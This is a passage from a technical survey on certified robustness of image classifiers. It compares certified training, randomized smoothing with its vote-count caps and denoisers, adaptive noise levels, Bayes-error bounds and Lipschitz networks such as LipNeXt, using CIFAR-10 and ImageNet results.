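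Tuning accounts for part of the apparent progress. *CTBENCH* reports that the claimed advantage of recent methods shrank considerably once the older ones were trained and verified with equal care. For CC-DIST, De Palma reports a certified accuracy of 64.43% at 2/255, averaged over several runs, but Melis and colleagues obtained 59.80% when they trained it with their own teacher and AD-CERT's settings. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the difference.

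A single pair of figures also doesn't show how a method trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore searched 300 settings per method and radius for the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on both measures. At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP reached the front for all methods combined. At 8/255, every method was on it, and the two oldest, IBP and CROWN-IBP, gave the best certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

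They also tried choosing settings on a held-out fifth of the training images instead of on the test images, and every front was worse. Published accuracies mostly come from tuning on the test set, so they are somewhat too high.

### Where AD-CERT loses its accuracy

Sorting the test images by outcome gives these shares for AD-CERT's two CIFAR-10 networks.

| Share of test images | 2/255 | 8/255 | Change in points |
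|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 20.79% | 46.31% | +25.52 |
| Broken by AutoAttack | 10.82% | 17.00% | +6.18 |
| Undecided | 3.31% | 0.85% | −2.46 |
| Certified | 65.08% | 35.84% | −29.24 |

Most of the 29-point fall in certified accuracy comes from images that the second network misclassifies even when unaltered. A perfect verifier with unlimited time could add at most 3.31 points at 2/255 and 0.85 points at 8/255. Longer running times seem to achieve little of that gain, since Kaulen and colleagues found the same fronts on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 100 seconds per image as with 1,000.

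Verification was also faster at 8/255, taking about 10 hours on part of a GPU, compared with about 73 hours at 2/255. A larger radius makes verification harder for a fixed network, but the 8/255 network was trained with much more pressure towards tight intervals, and fewer of its images survived AutoAttack and needed a proof.

The teachers share the students' architecture but are hard to verify, so comparing the two shows how much accuracy is lost in making a network certifiable. The students' clean accuracy is 9.5 points lower than the teachers' at 2/255 and 19.9 points lower at 8/255. Under AutoAttack the gap is only 4.0 points at 2/255 and 5.3 points at 8/255, where the teacher scores 41.99%. In net terms, the teachers would lose much of their extra clean accuracy under attack.

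The accuracy lost by requiring a proof therefore depends on how often inputs are attacked. Under constant attack, the student's certified accuracy is 7.3 points below the teacher's empirical accuracy at 2/255 and 6.2 points below it at 8/255. If nearly all inputs are unaltered, the loss at 8/255 is close to 20 points.

A more robust teacher does not noticeably help at 8/255. Melis and colleagues tried four teachers, with accuracies under AutoAttack from 35.93% to 42.55%. The students' certified accuracies ranged from 35.21% to 35.84%, and the most robust teacher did not produce the best student.

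### Other datasets and another architecture

The low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 reflects the kind of image as well as the size of the radius. On MNIST, AD-CERT certifies 98.53% of images at a radius of 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3, which is more than 76/255. Its clean accuracy at 0.3 is 98.85%, 0.6 points below the teacher's. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can undo a change of 0.3 by rounding each pixel to black or white, whichever is nearer. A colour photograph holds much of its information in smaller brightness differences, which an attacker can erase.

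TinyImageNet is hard even when each pixel may change by only one brightness step. AD-CERT reaches 40.06% clean accuracy, 31.14% accuracy under AutoAttack and 28.19% certified accuracy. As on CIFAR-10, the images the network gets wrong without an attack far outnumber those the verifier leaves undecided.

SortNet reaches 40.39%, so the plateau near 36% is not a limit of CIFAR-10 itself. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced the network in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. The CIFAR-10 version has six fully connected layers of 5,120 units each. Its design ensures that no class score changes by more than the largest change to any input value. If the top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, the prediction is therefore certified without bound propagation.

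At 8/255, SortNet certifies 4.55 points more than AD-CERT and has higher clean accuracy. It certifies 8.14 points less than AD-CERT at 2/255, and 10 points less on TinyImageNet. SortNet's built-in constraint seems to hurt it a lot at small radii, where training has to push a ReLU network only slightly towards tight intervals, and to help at 8/255, where training has to push hard.

*CTBENCH* also found that certified networks share many of their mistakes. Some images may be hard for any robust classifier, or interval training may repeatedly fail on the same images. SortNet's higher score suggests that interval training is responsible for at least some of the shared mistakes.

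### The gap to the best empirical defence

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the leaderboard's 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found an average accuracy under attack of 53.44%. The best entry reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. Its accuracy under attack is higher than the clean accuracy of AD-CERT's network for 8/255.

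*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) holds the record. It modifies an adversarially trained network by replacing values close to their average with the average itself before each activation function. Attackers often exploit these small variations, which the network hardly needs. The change raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. The operation's gradient is zero wherever it blocks a variation, so gradient-based attacks get no guidance there. An attack designed around the operation might therefore remove part of the gain.

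The record is 39.4 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy at the same radius, but the two networks differ in much more than the proof. The record network has 94 layers, compared with seven. Leading entries also commonly train on large numbers of computer-generated images in addition to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. AD-CERT's teacher, a small network without a certificate, gives a point of comparison in between:

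- 33.3 points separate the record network from the teacher, both measured under AutoAttack. Size, data and training recipe account for this part.
- 5.3 points separate the teacher from the student under AutoAttack, which is the cost of certified training.
- 0.85 points are the student's undecided images.

The breakdown does not imply that a certified network of 94 layers would gain 33 points. Interval bounds on untrained networks get looser with depth and width, so a larger network makes certified training harder even though it helps adversarial training. The record network's certified accuracy is unknown, and current verifiers are unlikely to establish it, since they failed on the much smaller teachers.

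Even empirical robustness lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the leaderboard entries were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The record network is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%.

### Whether overlapping classes set a limit

Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that the data limit certified accuracy. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, and it exceeds zero whenever the same image could belong to two classes. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind. Requiring robustness raises the minimum error, because a classifier must give the same answer throughout the ball around each image. If the balls around a cat and a dog overlap, no classifier can be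 robust and correct on both.

Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each image evenly over its ball, which blurs the distribution of each class. They prove that blurring never reduces the Bayes error. To calculate the cap, they take the ideal classifier for the blurred data, count every blurred point within one radius of its decision boundary as an error, and add the label uncertainty that remains elsewhere. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this gives a cap of 67.49%. The best certified accuracy they cite is 62.84%, and AD-CERT has since reached 65.08%. If the cap were right, certified training could gain at most another 2.4 points at this radius.

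However, it relies on an estimate of how the classes are distributed. For two-dimensional toy data, Zhang and Sun can specify the distribution exactly or estimate it well. For CIFAR-10 they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds them up. In 3,072 dimensions, even tens of thousands of images are extremely sparse, and the estimated overlap between classes depends largely on the width of the bumps.

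Other researchers object that real image classes are well separated. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that people in a relabelling study disagreed on the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images. But people can disagree about an image even when no image of another class lies within two brightness steps of it. Zhang and Sun's own estimates of the Bayes error, 3.1% to 5.2% for their two image datasets, are also far too small to explain a loss of 32.5%. Most of the loss comes from the blurring and the strip around the boundary.

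The formula also counts the attacker's move twice, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose that every image is a single number, that all images of class A are at 0 and all images of class B at 1, and that the attacker can move an image by up to 0.4. A classifier that splits the line at 0.5 is right on every image under every attack, so its robust accuracy is 100%. Blurring spreads class A from −0.4 to 0.4 and class B from 0.6 to 1.4. The formula then discards the points from which another step of 0.4 could reach the other class's range. These are the points of A above 0.2 and the points of B below 0.8, a quarter of each class, so the formula gives a cap of 75%. That cap may apply to images that have already been randomly shifted, but researchers measure certified accuracy on the original test images.

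Measured accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the cap. It should apply to every classifier and fall as the radius grows, so at 8/255 it should be below 67.49%. The record network on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.28% of images under AutoAttack at that radius. Both figures can be right only if AutoAttack failed to find adversarial examples that exist for at least 7.8% of the test images.

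A certified result also suggests that the 67.49% cap is too low. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) builds a classifier from an image generator and certifies it by randomized smoothing. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, it certifies 82.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5. Changing every number in an image by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 0.435, so the certificates at 0.5 also cover the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. With 512 images the standard error is about two points, so 70.7% alone is weak evidence against the cap. But certified accuracy at 0.435 must be at least as high as at 0.5, and linear interpolation between the two measured values gives about 74%, which is about three standard errors above the cap.

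Overlapping balls still rule out robustness, and at some radius this must limit any classifier. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends this principle to a weaker requirement, that a network withstand most changes in the ball but not all. The unavoidable error under this requirement is at least as large as the unavoidable error for full robustness within a much smaller ball. For CIFAR-10, the radius at which overlap starts to limit classifiers is still unknown.

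## ImageNet under random noise: certificates from randomized smoothing

Certified training has mostly been limited to small networks and small images. Randomized smoothing scales to ImageNet because it treats the network as a black box, and the proof requires only a count of the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. The guarantee covers perturbations of limited ℓ2 size and becomes much weaker when converted to ℓ∞.

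### From a majority vote to a radius

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary network, called the base classifier, and a noise level σ. It makes a noisy copy of an ImageNet photograph by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the photograph's 150,528 values. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to return for such a copy.

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an ℓ2 norm of 194, while the certified changes have a norm of about 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random change masks the small adversarial one, and they make this exact in their proof.

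Suppose the base classifier returns "panda" on 99% of the noisy copies of the panda photograph. An attacker who adds a change δ to the photograph shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only the 99% share, so it considers the base classifier with that share that does worst on the shifted cloud. This classifier misclassifies the 1% of original copies that become relatively most common after the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, these are the copies farthest in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier therefore returns "panda" on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and another class on the other side.

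Now only the position along δ matters. In units of σ, it follows a standard bell curve. Write Φ(z) for the share of that curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, the boundary lies at 2.33. A change of ℓ2 size r shifts the curve by r/σ and leaves a share of Φ(2.33 − r/σ) on the panda side. With σ = 0.5, this is 91% for r = 0.5 and 63% for r = 1.0, and it reaches 50% at r = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The smoothed classifier returns "panda" for every smaller change. In general, if the correct class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

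R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The same calculation applies to any two images, so their values of σΦ⁻¹(p) differ by at most the ℓ2 distance between them. Smoothing thus gives any network the kind of Lipschitz constant that Lipschitz networks get from their architecture.

No formula based on p alone can certify a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary really does change its answer just beyond 1.16. Taking the runner-up into account can help, though. If q is the highest probability of any other class, the radius is

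R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

which can be positive even when p is below one half. For σ = 0.5, p = 45% and q = 20%, it is 0.18, while the simpler formula certifies nothing. The difficulty is statistical. On ImageNet, a program has to bound 1,000 probabilities at once, and dividing the permitted failure probability among them loosens every bound. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the loss by bounding the rarely chosen classes as a group. The simpler formula remains the usual choice.

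### What a limited number of votes can prove

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it by running the base classifier on n noisy copies and counting the votes. The program then calculates a lower bound on p that has a probability of at most α, usually 0.001, of being wrong. The standard method, the Clopper–Pearson bound, takes the smallest p that would produce at least that many correct votes with a probability of at least α. For a unanimous vote that probability is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n). With 10,000 votes and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is 3.20, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.20σ, however robust the image is.

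| Votes, all for one class | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

The cap explains sudden drops in published results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 that certifies 35.30% of images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0. The cap was 0.80 because the evaluation used 10,000 votes. With σ = 0.5, the cap was 1.60, and the same classifier certifies 11.22% at 1.5 and none at 1.75. Certifying even one image at 1.0 with σ = 0.25 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, so the zeros do not mean that an attack succeeded on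 every image.

Given this cap, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet table likely contains a misprint. It lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0, with 19% of images certified. But they used at most 100,000 votes, and at a failure probability of 0.001 that noise level cannot certify a radius above 1.91. The 19% probably belongs to the network with σ = 1.0, which they also used for a radius of 3.0. If so, the clean accuracy should be 44%, not the 57% listed.

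Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 votes each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image, according to *RRISE* (2026). In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue from a formula for the average loss of radius that 100 to 1,000 times fewer votes would do almost as well. But going from 100,000 votes to 1,000 reduces the radius by about 15% for an image whose top class gets 80% of the votes, and by 35% for one with a unanimous vote. Using fewer votes therefore suits applications that need only a small radius.

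*LipNeXt* (2026), which favours deterministic certificates, objects that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more votes. Whether 0.1% is too high depends on the application. Lowering the rate takes fewer extra votes than the objection suggests, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the failure probability. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about twice as many votes for the same radius.

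### Why more noise costs accuracy

The radius is proportional to σ, so doubling the noise doubles the radius if p stays the same. But p usually falls, because noise hides what is in the picture. The panda with p = 99% at σ = 0.5 has a radius of 1.16. At σ = 1.0, its radius is larger only if p stays above 88%. Easily recognised pictures may get a larger radius, while others get no certificate because p falls to 50% or below.

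Sun and colleagues tested one ImageNet classifier at two noise levels, and the results show the trade-off. With σ = 0.5, its clean accuracy is 74.4% and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is 52.4%. With σ = 1.0, these fall to 56.0% and 37.4%. The higher noise level does better only at a radius of 2.0, where its certified accuracy is 24.0% and the lower level's is zero because the radius exceeds its cap.

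Large images tolerate more noise than small ones. Averaging each 4×4 block of pixels turns a 224×224 image into a 56×56 image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four, so σ = 1.0 obscures the large image about as much as σ = 0.25 obscures the small one. A fixed ℓ2 radius is also a weaker guarantee at high resolution. A visible change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 on the small image has a norm of 4 on the large one, because each pixel becomes a block of 16. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 radii are therefore not directly comparable.

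The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it certifies very little unless the classifier is accurate on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed networks trained without noise, using σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes. Even at a radius of zero, certified accuracy was 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Training on noisy images raised it to 63.4% and 56.5%.

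### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing avoids that special training by removing noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so a denoiser followed by a classifier counts as one base classifier and the certificate still holds. In 2022, Carlini and co-workers used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. They are trained to do this by estimating the noise that was added to training images in known amounts.

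The smoothing program first finds the step at which the diffusion model expects noise of level σ, and rescales the noisy copy to match. It then asks the model for one estimate of the noise and subtracts it. Running all the remaining steps would produce a sharper picture, but it would take longer and the errors would accumulate. If ε is the actual noise in units of σ and ε̂ is the estimate, the cleaned image is

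x + σ(ε − ε̂)

In practice, the denoiser's estimate of the original image x has some error, which grows with σ. A strong denoiser lets more images keep a large majority at a given noise level, but the trade-off between radius and accuracy remains.

Because of the leftover error, the classifier also receives images unlike those it was trained on. To address this, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, draw random noise, adjust it by one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, denoise the resulting image and train the classifier on it. Carlini and co-workers had also trained on denoised images, but only with unadjusted random noise.

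On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. The table gives certified accuracy, or clean accuracy at radius 0. The second and third columns use the better of σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 at each radius, and the last two show each noise level separately.

| ℓ2 radius | Classifier unchanged | Trained on random noise | Trained on adjusted noise, σ = 0.5 | Trained on adjusted noise, σ = 1.0 |
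|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 0% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 32% | 0% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 0% | 29% |

The new method's main curve uses the higher of the last two columns at each radius, which gives certified accuracies of 74%, 64%, 56%, 40%, 38% and 29% at radii from 0.5 to 3.0. Six years earlier, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. Both curves combine separate classifiers for different noise levels, and the new curve's drop from 56% to 40% between radii 1.5 and 2.0 comes largely from switching classifiers. The classifier with σ = 1.0 falls by only 9 points over that interval, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 11 points lower.

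Each figure comes from 100 test images, so its standard error is four to five points. The method's advantage over training on random noise is 5 to 7 points at most radii and 1 point at radius 2.0, so the evidence at any one radius is weak. The method also beats that baseline at medium and large radii on 500 CIFAR-10 images, where the standard error is about two points.

CIFAR-10 results also show where denoising helps. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method without a denoiser, trains the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. It certifies 74.9% of images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 69.6% for the newer denoising method from Hedayatnia and colleagues. At a radius of 1.0, SmoothAdv certifies 39.6% and the denoising method 46.6%. Small radii require only modest noise, which the classifier can learn to handle directly, so the denoiser's errors reduce accuracy more than its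 noise removal improves it. Large radii require so much noise that the classifier can't recognise the images without denoising.

### A separate noise level for each image

The proof above does not allow a program to choose σ separately for each image, even though the best noise level differs between images. The proof compares two bell curves of equal width, and an attacker who alters the image might also alter the choice of σ. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested such a selector and found that it beat fixed noise, assuming that nobody attacks the selector, which a certificate cannot assume.

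Sun and colleagues solve the problem by certifying the selector as well. They prove that the radius formula still holds if σ is constant throughout the ball around the image, even if it varies elsewhere. Their selector is a smoothed classifier whose classes are the available noise levels. It votes on noisy copies of the image with a fixed σ of 1.0, and the smoothing theorem gives a radius within which its choice cannot change. The main classifier then votes with the chosen σ, which gives a second radius. The certified radius is the smaller of the two.

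Either vote can produce a false certificate, so each gets half of the permitted failure probability. This barely reduces the radius, which drops from 2.290 to 2.288 for σ = 1.0, 100,000 votes and 99% for the correct class. The second vote raises the time per CIFAR-10 image from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds with 10,000 votes. Training adds more computation because the selector learns from images labelled with their best noise level. Finding those labels for ImageNet took 128 graphics processors about 42 hours.

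The ImageNet results below include Multiscale, an earlier method with adaptive noise, which picks the highest noise level that certifies the image. Both adaptive methods use fine-tuned components, while the two classifiers with fixed noise use pretrained components unchanged.

| ℓ2 radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
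| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing improves on Multiscale by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At every radius in the table, the better of the two fixed noise levels beats dual smoothing, but dual smoothing uses a single classifier for all radii. Compared with fixed σ = 0.5, it loses at most 4.4 points at radii up to 1.5 and certifies 17.0% at 2.0, where the fixed level certifies nothing. Compared with fixed σ = 1.0, it gains 18 points of clean accuracy and loses 7 points at 2.0.

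The case for dual smoothing is stronger on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 70.53%, against 47.98% for fixed σ = 1.0, and it also certifies more images at large radii (6.65% against 4.89% at radius 2.0). Fixed σ = 0.5 certifies more images than dual smoothing at medium radii, such as 0.75 (38.20% against 34.15%), but none beyond 1.60.

If the selector always chose the best noise level and its own certified radius were large enough, dual smoothing would match or beat every fixed noise level at every radius. The shortfall therefore measures how hard it is to make and certify that choice. When Sun and colleagues added a fourth noise level, 0.75, to the three they used for CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell at every radius they tested.

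### How far beyond the radius an attack must go

How far beyond the certified radius the nearest successful attack lies depends on the shape of the region where the base classifier returns the correct class. If that region has a flat boundary, as in the proof, some attacks succeed immediately beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues show that this holds for every two-class linear classifier.

Now suppose the base classifier returns "panda" on all images within some fixed distance of the photograph and on no others, and this region again contains 99% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5. The certified radius is still 1.16. But the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and a shift in one of them hardly alters how far the copies lie from the photograph. By the usual formulas for such distances, most copies are still classified as "panda" until the attacker's change reaches a size of about 17.9.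 The smoothed classifier therefore withstands changes 15 times as large as its certificate guarantees, and extra votes would not close the gap, because p is the same in both examples.

Real networks have more complicated decision regions than the flat-boundary worst case. Delattre and colleagues describe a persistent gap between the certified and empirical robustness of smoothed classifiers, which they note better confidence intervals do not fully explain. They propose a certificate that also uses the Lipschitz constant of the base classifier. In the flat-boundary worst case, the output jumps from one class to another, which is impossible for a network whose class probabilities change gradually. Excluding that case allows a larger certified radius, but it requires a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so the certificate depends partly on the network's internals, unlike standard smoothing.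 Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, and the bounds that are easy to compute are often very loose.

*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) studies how smoothed classifiers respond to black-box attacks, which use only the classifier's answers. They found a major mismatch between the smoothing settings that give high certified robustness and those that stop such attacks while preserving accuracy. A larger certified radius therefore does not reliably indicate that a smoothed classifier will withstand attacks better in practice.

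The theorem applies to a classifier that uses exact probabilities, but a deployed program has to decide from a limited number of votes. If an attacker changes the panda photograph by 1.1, just inside its certified radius of 1.16, the correct class's probability may fall as low as 55%. With 100 votes and two classes, the majority would then be wrong about one time in seven. The standard procedure abstains when the vote is this close, which prevents most wrong answers but lets an attacker stop the program from answering.

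### Certificates without the votes

Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of the computation with Laplace-bridged smoothing. It takes 10.8 seconds per image on ImageNet instead of 123.5, and is up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. They also report much higher certified accuracies, for example 75.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 46.6% at that radius with a diffusion model and special training.

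The method runs the network once on the clean image and computes how the network's internal features respond to tiny changes in the input. It then treats the network as linear around the image, so that Gaussian noise in the input produces Gaussian noise in the class scores. It replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. It draws 100,000 such lists, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound from the count and substitutes that bound for p in σΦ⁻¹(p).

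The result is an approximation, not a certificate. The smoothing theorem requires a lower bound on how often the real network returns the class on noisy copies. The Clopper–Pearson bound in the last step covers only the error from drawing a limited number of lists from the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of replacing the Gaussian scores with that distribution, but it holds only when the scores vary little and contains a constant that depends on the image. Nothing bounds the error of treating the network as linear. That step assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 size of 28.

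Their own results suggest the error is very large. At a radius of zero, ordinary and Laplace-bridged smoothing both test whether the correct class wins more than half of the noisy copies. Ordinary smoothing uses 100,000 real votes, which is enough to decide all but the closest cases. For networks trained without noise, it confirms a correct majority on 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.4% of ImageNet images, while the Laplace-bridged method reports one on 85.4% and 67.0%. On about 77% of the CIFAR-10 images, then, the approximation reports a correct majority that the real votes do not support.

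Treating the approximation itself as the classifier does not make the certificate valid either. The theorem works because neighbouring images share most of their noisy copies, which limits how fast p can change from one image to the next. The Laplace-bridged estimate uses a new linear approximation at every image, and nothing limits how much two neighbouring approximations can differ. The reported accuracies therefore do not belong on the same curve as those from ordinary smoothing.

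*RRISE* also replaces the votes with a prediction, but then corrects it. A second network learns to predict the vote shares, and a one-time conformal calibration converts its predictions into radii that are valid with high probability. Conformal calibration compares predictions with known results on held-out examples, and its guarantees normally hold on average over new inputs that resemble those examples. Ordinary smoothing instead limits the chance of a false certificate for each image separately, including an unusual one picked by an attacker.

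## LipNeXt: a network whose output cannot change quickly

A Lipschitz network limits how far its class scores can move when the input moves, so it can prove a radius in a single run, while randomized smoothing needs thousands of votes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such networks, reports that a certificate takes the same computation as one ordinary prediction. LipNeXt, which Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University introduced in January 2026, applies the idea to image classifiers with up to two billion parameters.

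### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. If an attacker changes the input by an ℓ2 distance of r, the list of class scores then moves by an ℓ2 distance of at most r. Lowering the correct score by a and raising the runner-up's by b reduces the margin by a + b, but it moves the scores by √(a² + b²), which cannot exceed r. The best the attacker can do is to make a and b equal, at r/√2 each, which reduces the margin by √2·r. The decision is therefore safe for every

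r < margin / √2

With a Lipschitz constant of L instead of 1, the radius is margin/(√2·L). SortNet's rule for ℓ∞ has 2ε in place of √2·r.

An image with a margin of 0.3 has a certified radius of 0.3/√2 = 0.212, which covers the standard test radius of 36/255 (0.141) but not 72/255 (0.282). Certifying it at 72/255 would require a margin of 0.40, and a radius of 1 would require a margin of 1.41. The image may still be robust at 72/255, since an attack succeeds only if some change to the input moves both scores at close to the maximum rate.

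Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the radius unchanged because, as Chiron and colleagues point out, it multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. To increase the radius, training has to widen the margins without increasing the Lipschitz constant.

### Why multiplying the layers' constants gives a loose bound

The formula uses L, which is NP-hard to compute exactly but easy to bound from above. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof that the Lipschitz constant of two layers in sequence is at most the product of their constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

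The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But together the layers return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Using the product would reduce the radius from 0.212 to 0.053.

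Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, explain that a layer's constant depends on the one direction it stretches most, and that these directions rarely line up from layer to layer. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore overestimates the constant of the whole network, and the error compounds with depth. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained small networks on two-dimensional data, where a grid search over the inputs gives a good estimate of the true constant. The product was 33 and the estimate 6.6 with four layers, compared with 19,248 and 17.1 with ten. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million, so a margin of 10 would give a radius of 0.0000002, a tiny fraction of one brightness step.

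Larger networks can have much worse bounds. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 145 million parameters under limits on its weights. To match an unconstrained model's 39.4% accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), they had to loosen the limits until the Lipschitz bound reached 10²⁶⁴. Yet the largest internal value on a sample of 393,000 tokens was only 160. When they held the bound below 10, accuracy fell to 21.2%.

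A better calculation would not always help, because the true Lipschitz constant can also be large. Soleymani, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the constant can grow exponentially with depth in networks with normalization layers, which rescale internal values to a standard range.

Orthogonal layers avoid both problems. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, so it rotates or reflects its input and preserves every distance. It stretches no direction more than another, so misalignment cannot occur, and a stack of such matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The network has to learn under this constraint. Dividing each layer of a trained network by its Lipschitz constant also gives a 1-Lipschitz network, but as Prach and Lampert note, this shrinks the range of the scores by the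 product of those constants, and the margins shrink with it.

Their own method, AOL, rescales each column of a weight matrix by a factor that depends on the column's length and its overlap with the other columns. This guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any matrix. The rescaling shrinks the output least when the columns are at right angles, so training pushes the matrices towards orthogonality without explicitly requiring it.

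BRONet, the network whose CIFAR-10 losses the first section broke down, builds exactly orthogonal matrices from an unconstrained matrix V with the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. Some earlier methods only approximate an orthogonal matrix by repeated correction. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, which introduced BRONet, found that one of them had still not converged after 50 corrections from a common starting point. If a layer is not really orthogonal, its constant may exceed 1 and the certificate may be false.

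### Rotations, shifts and absolute values

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to a weight matrix, and the sum of an orthogonal matrix and a correction is generally not orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead, which keeps it on the orthogonal manifold, the set of all orthogonal matrices. The rotation is

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

where the program computes A from the gradient and makes it skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal.

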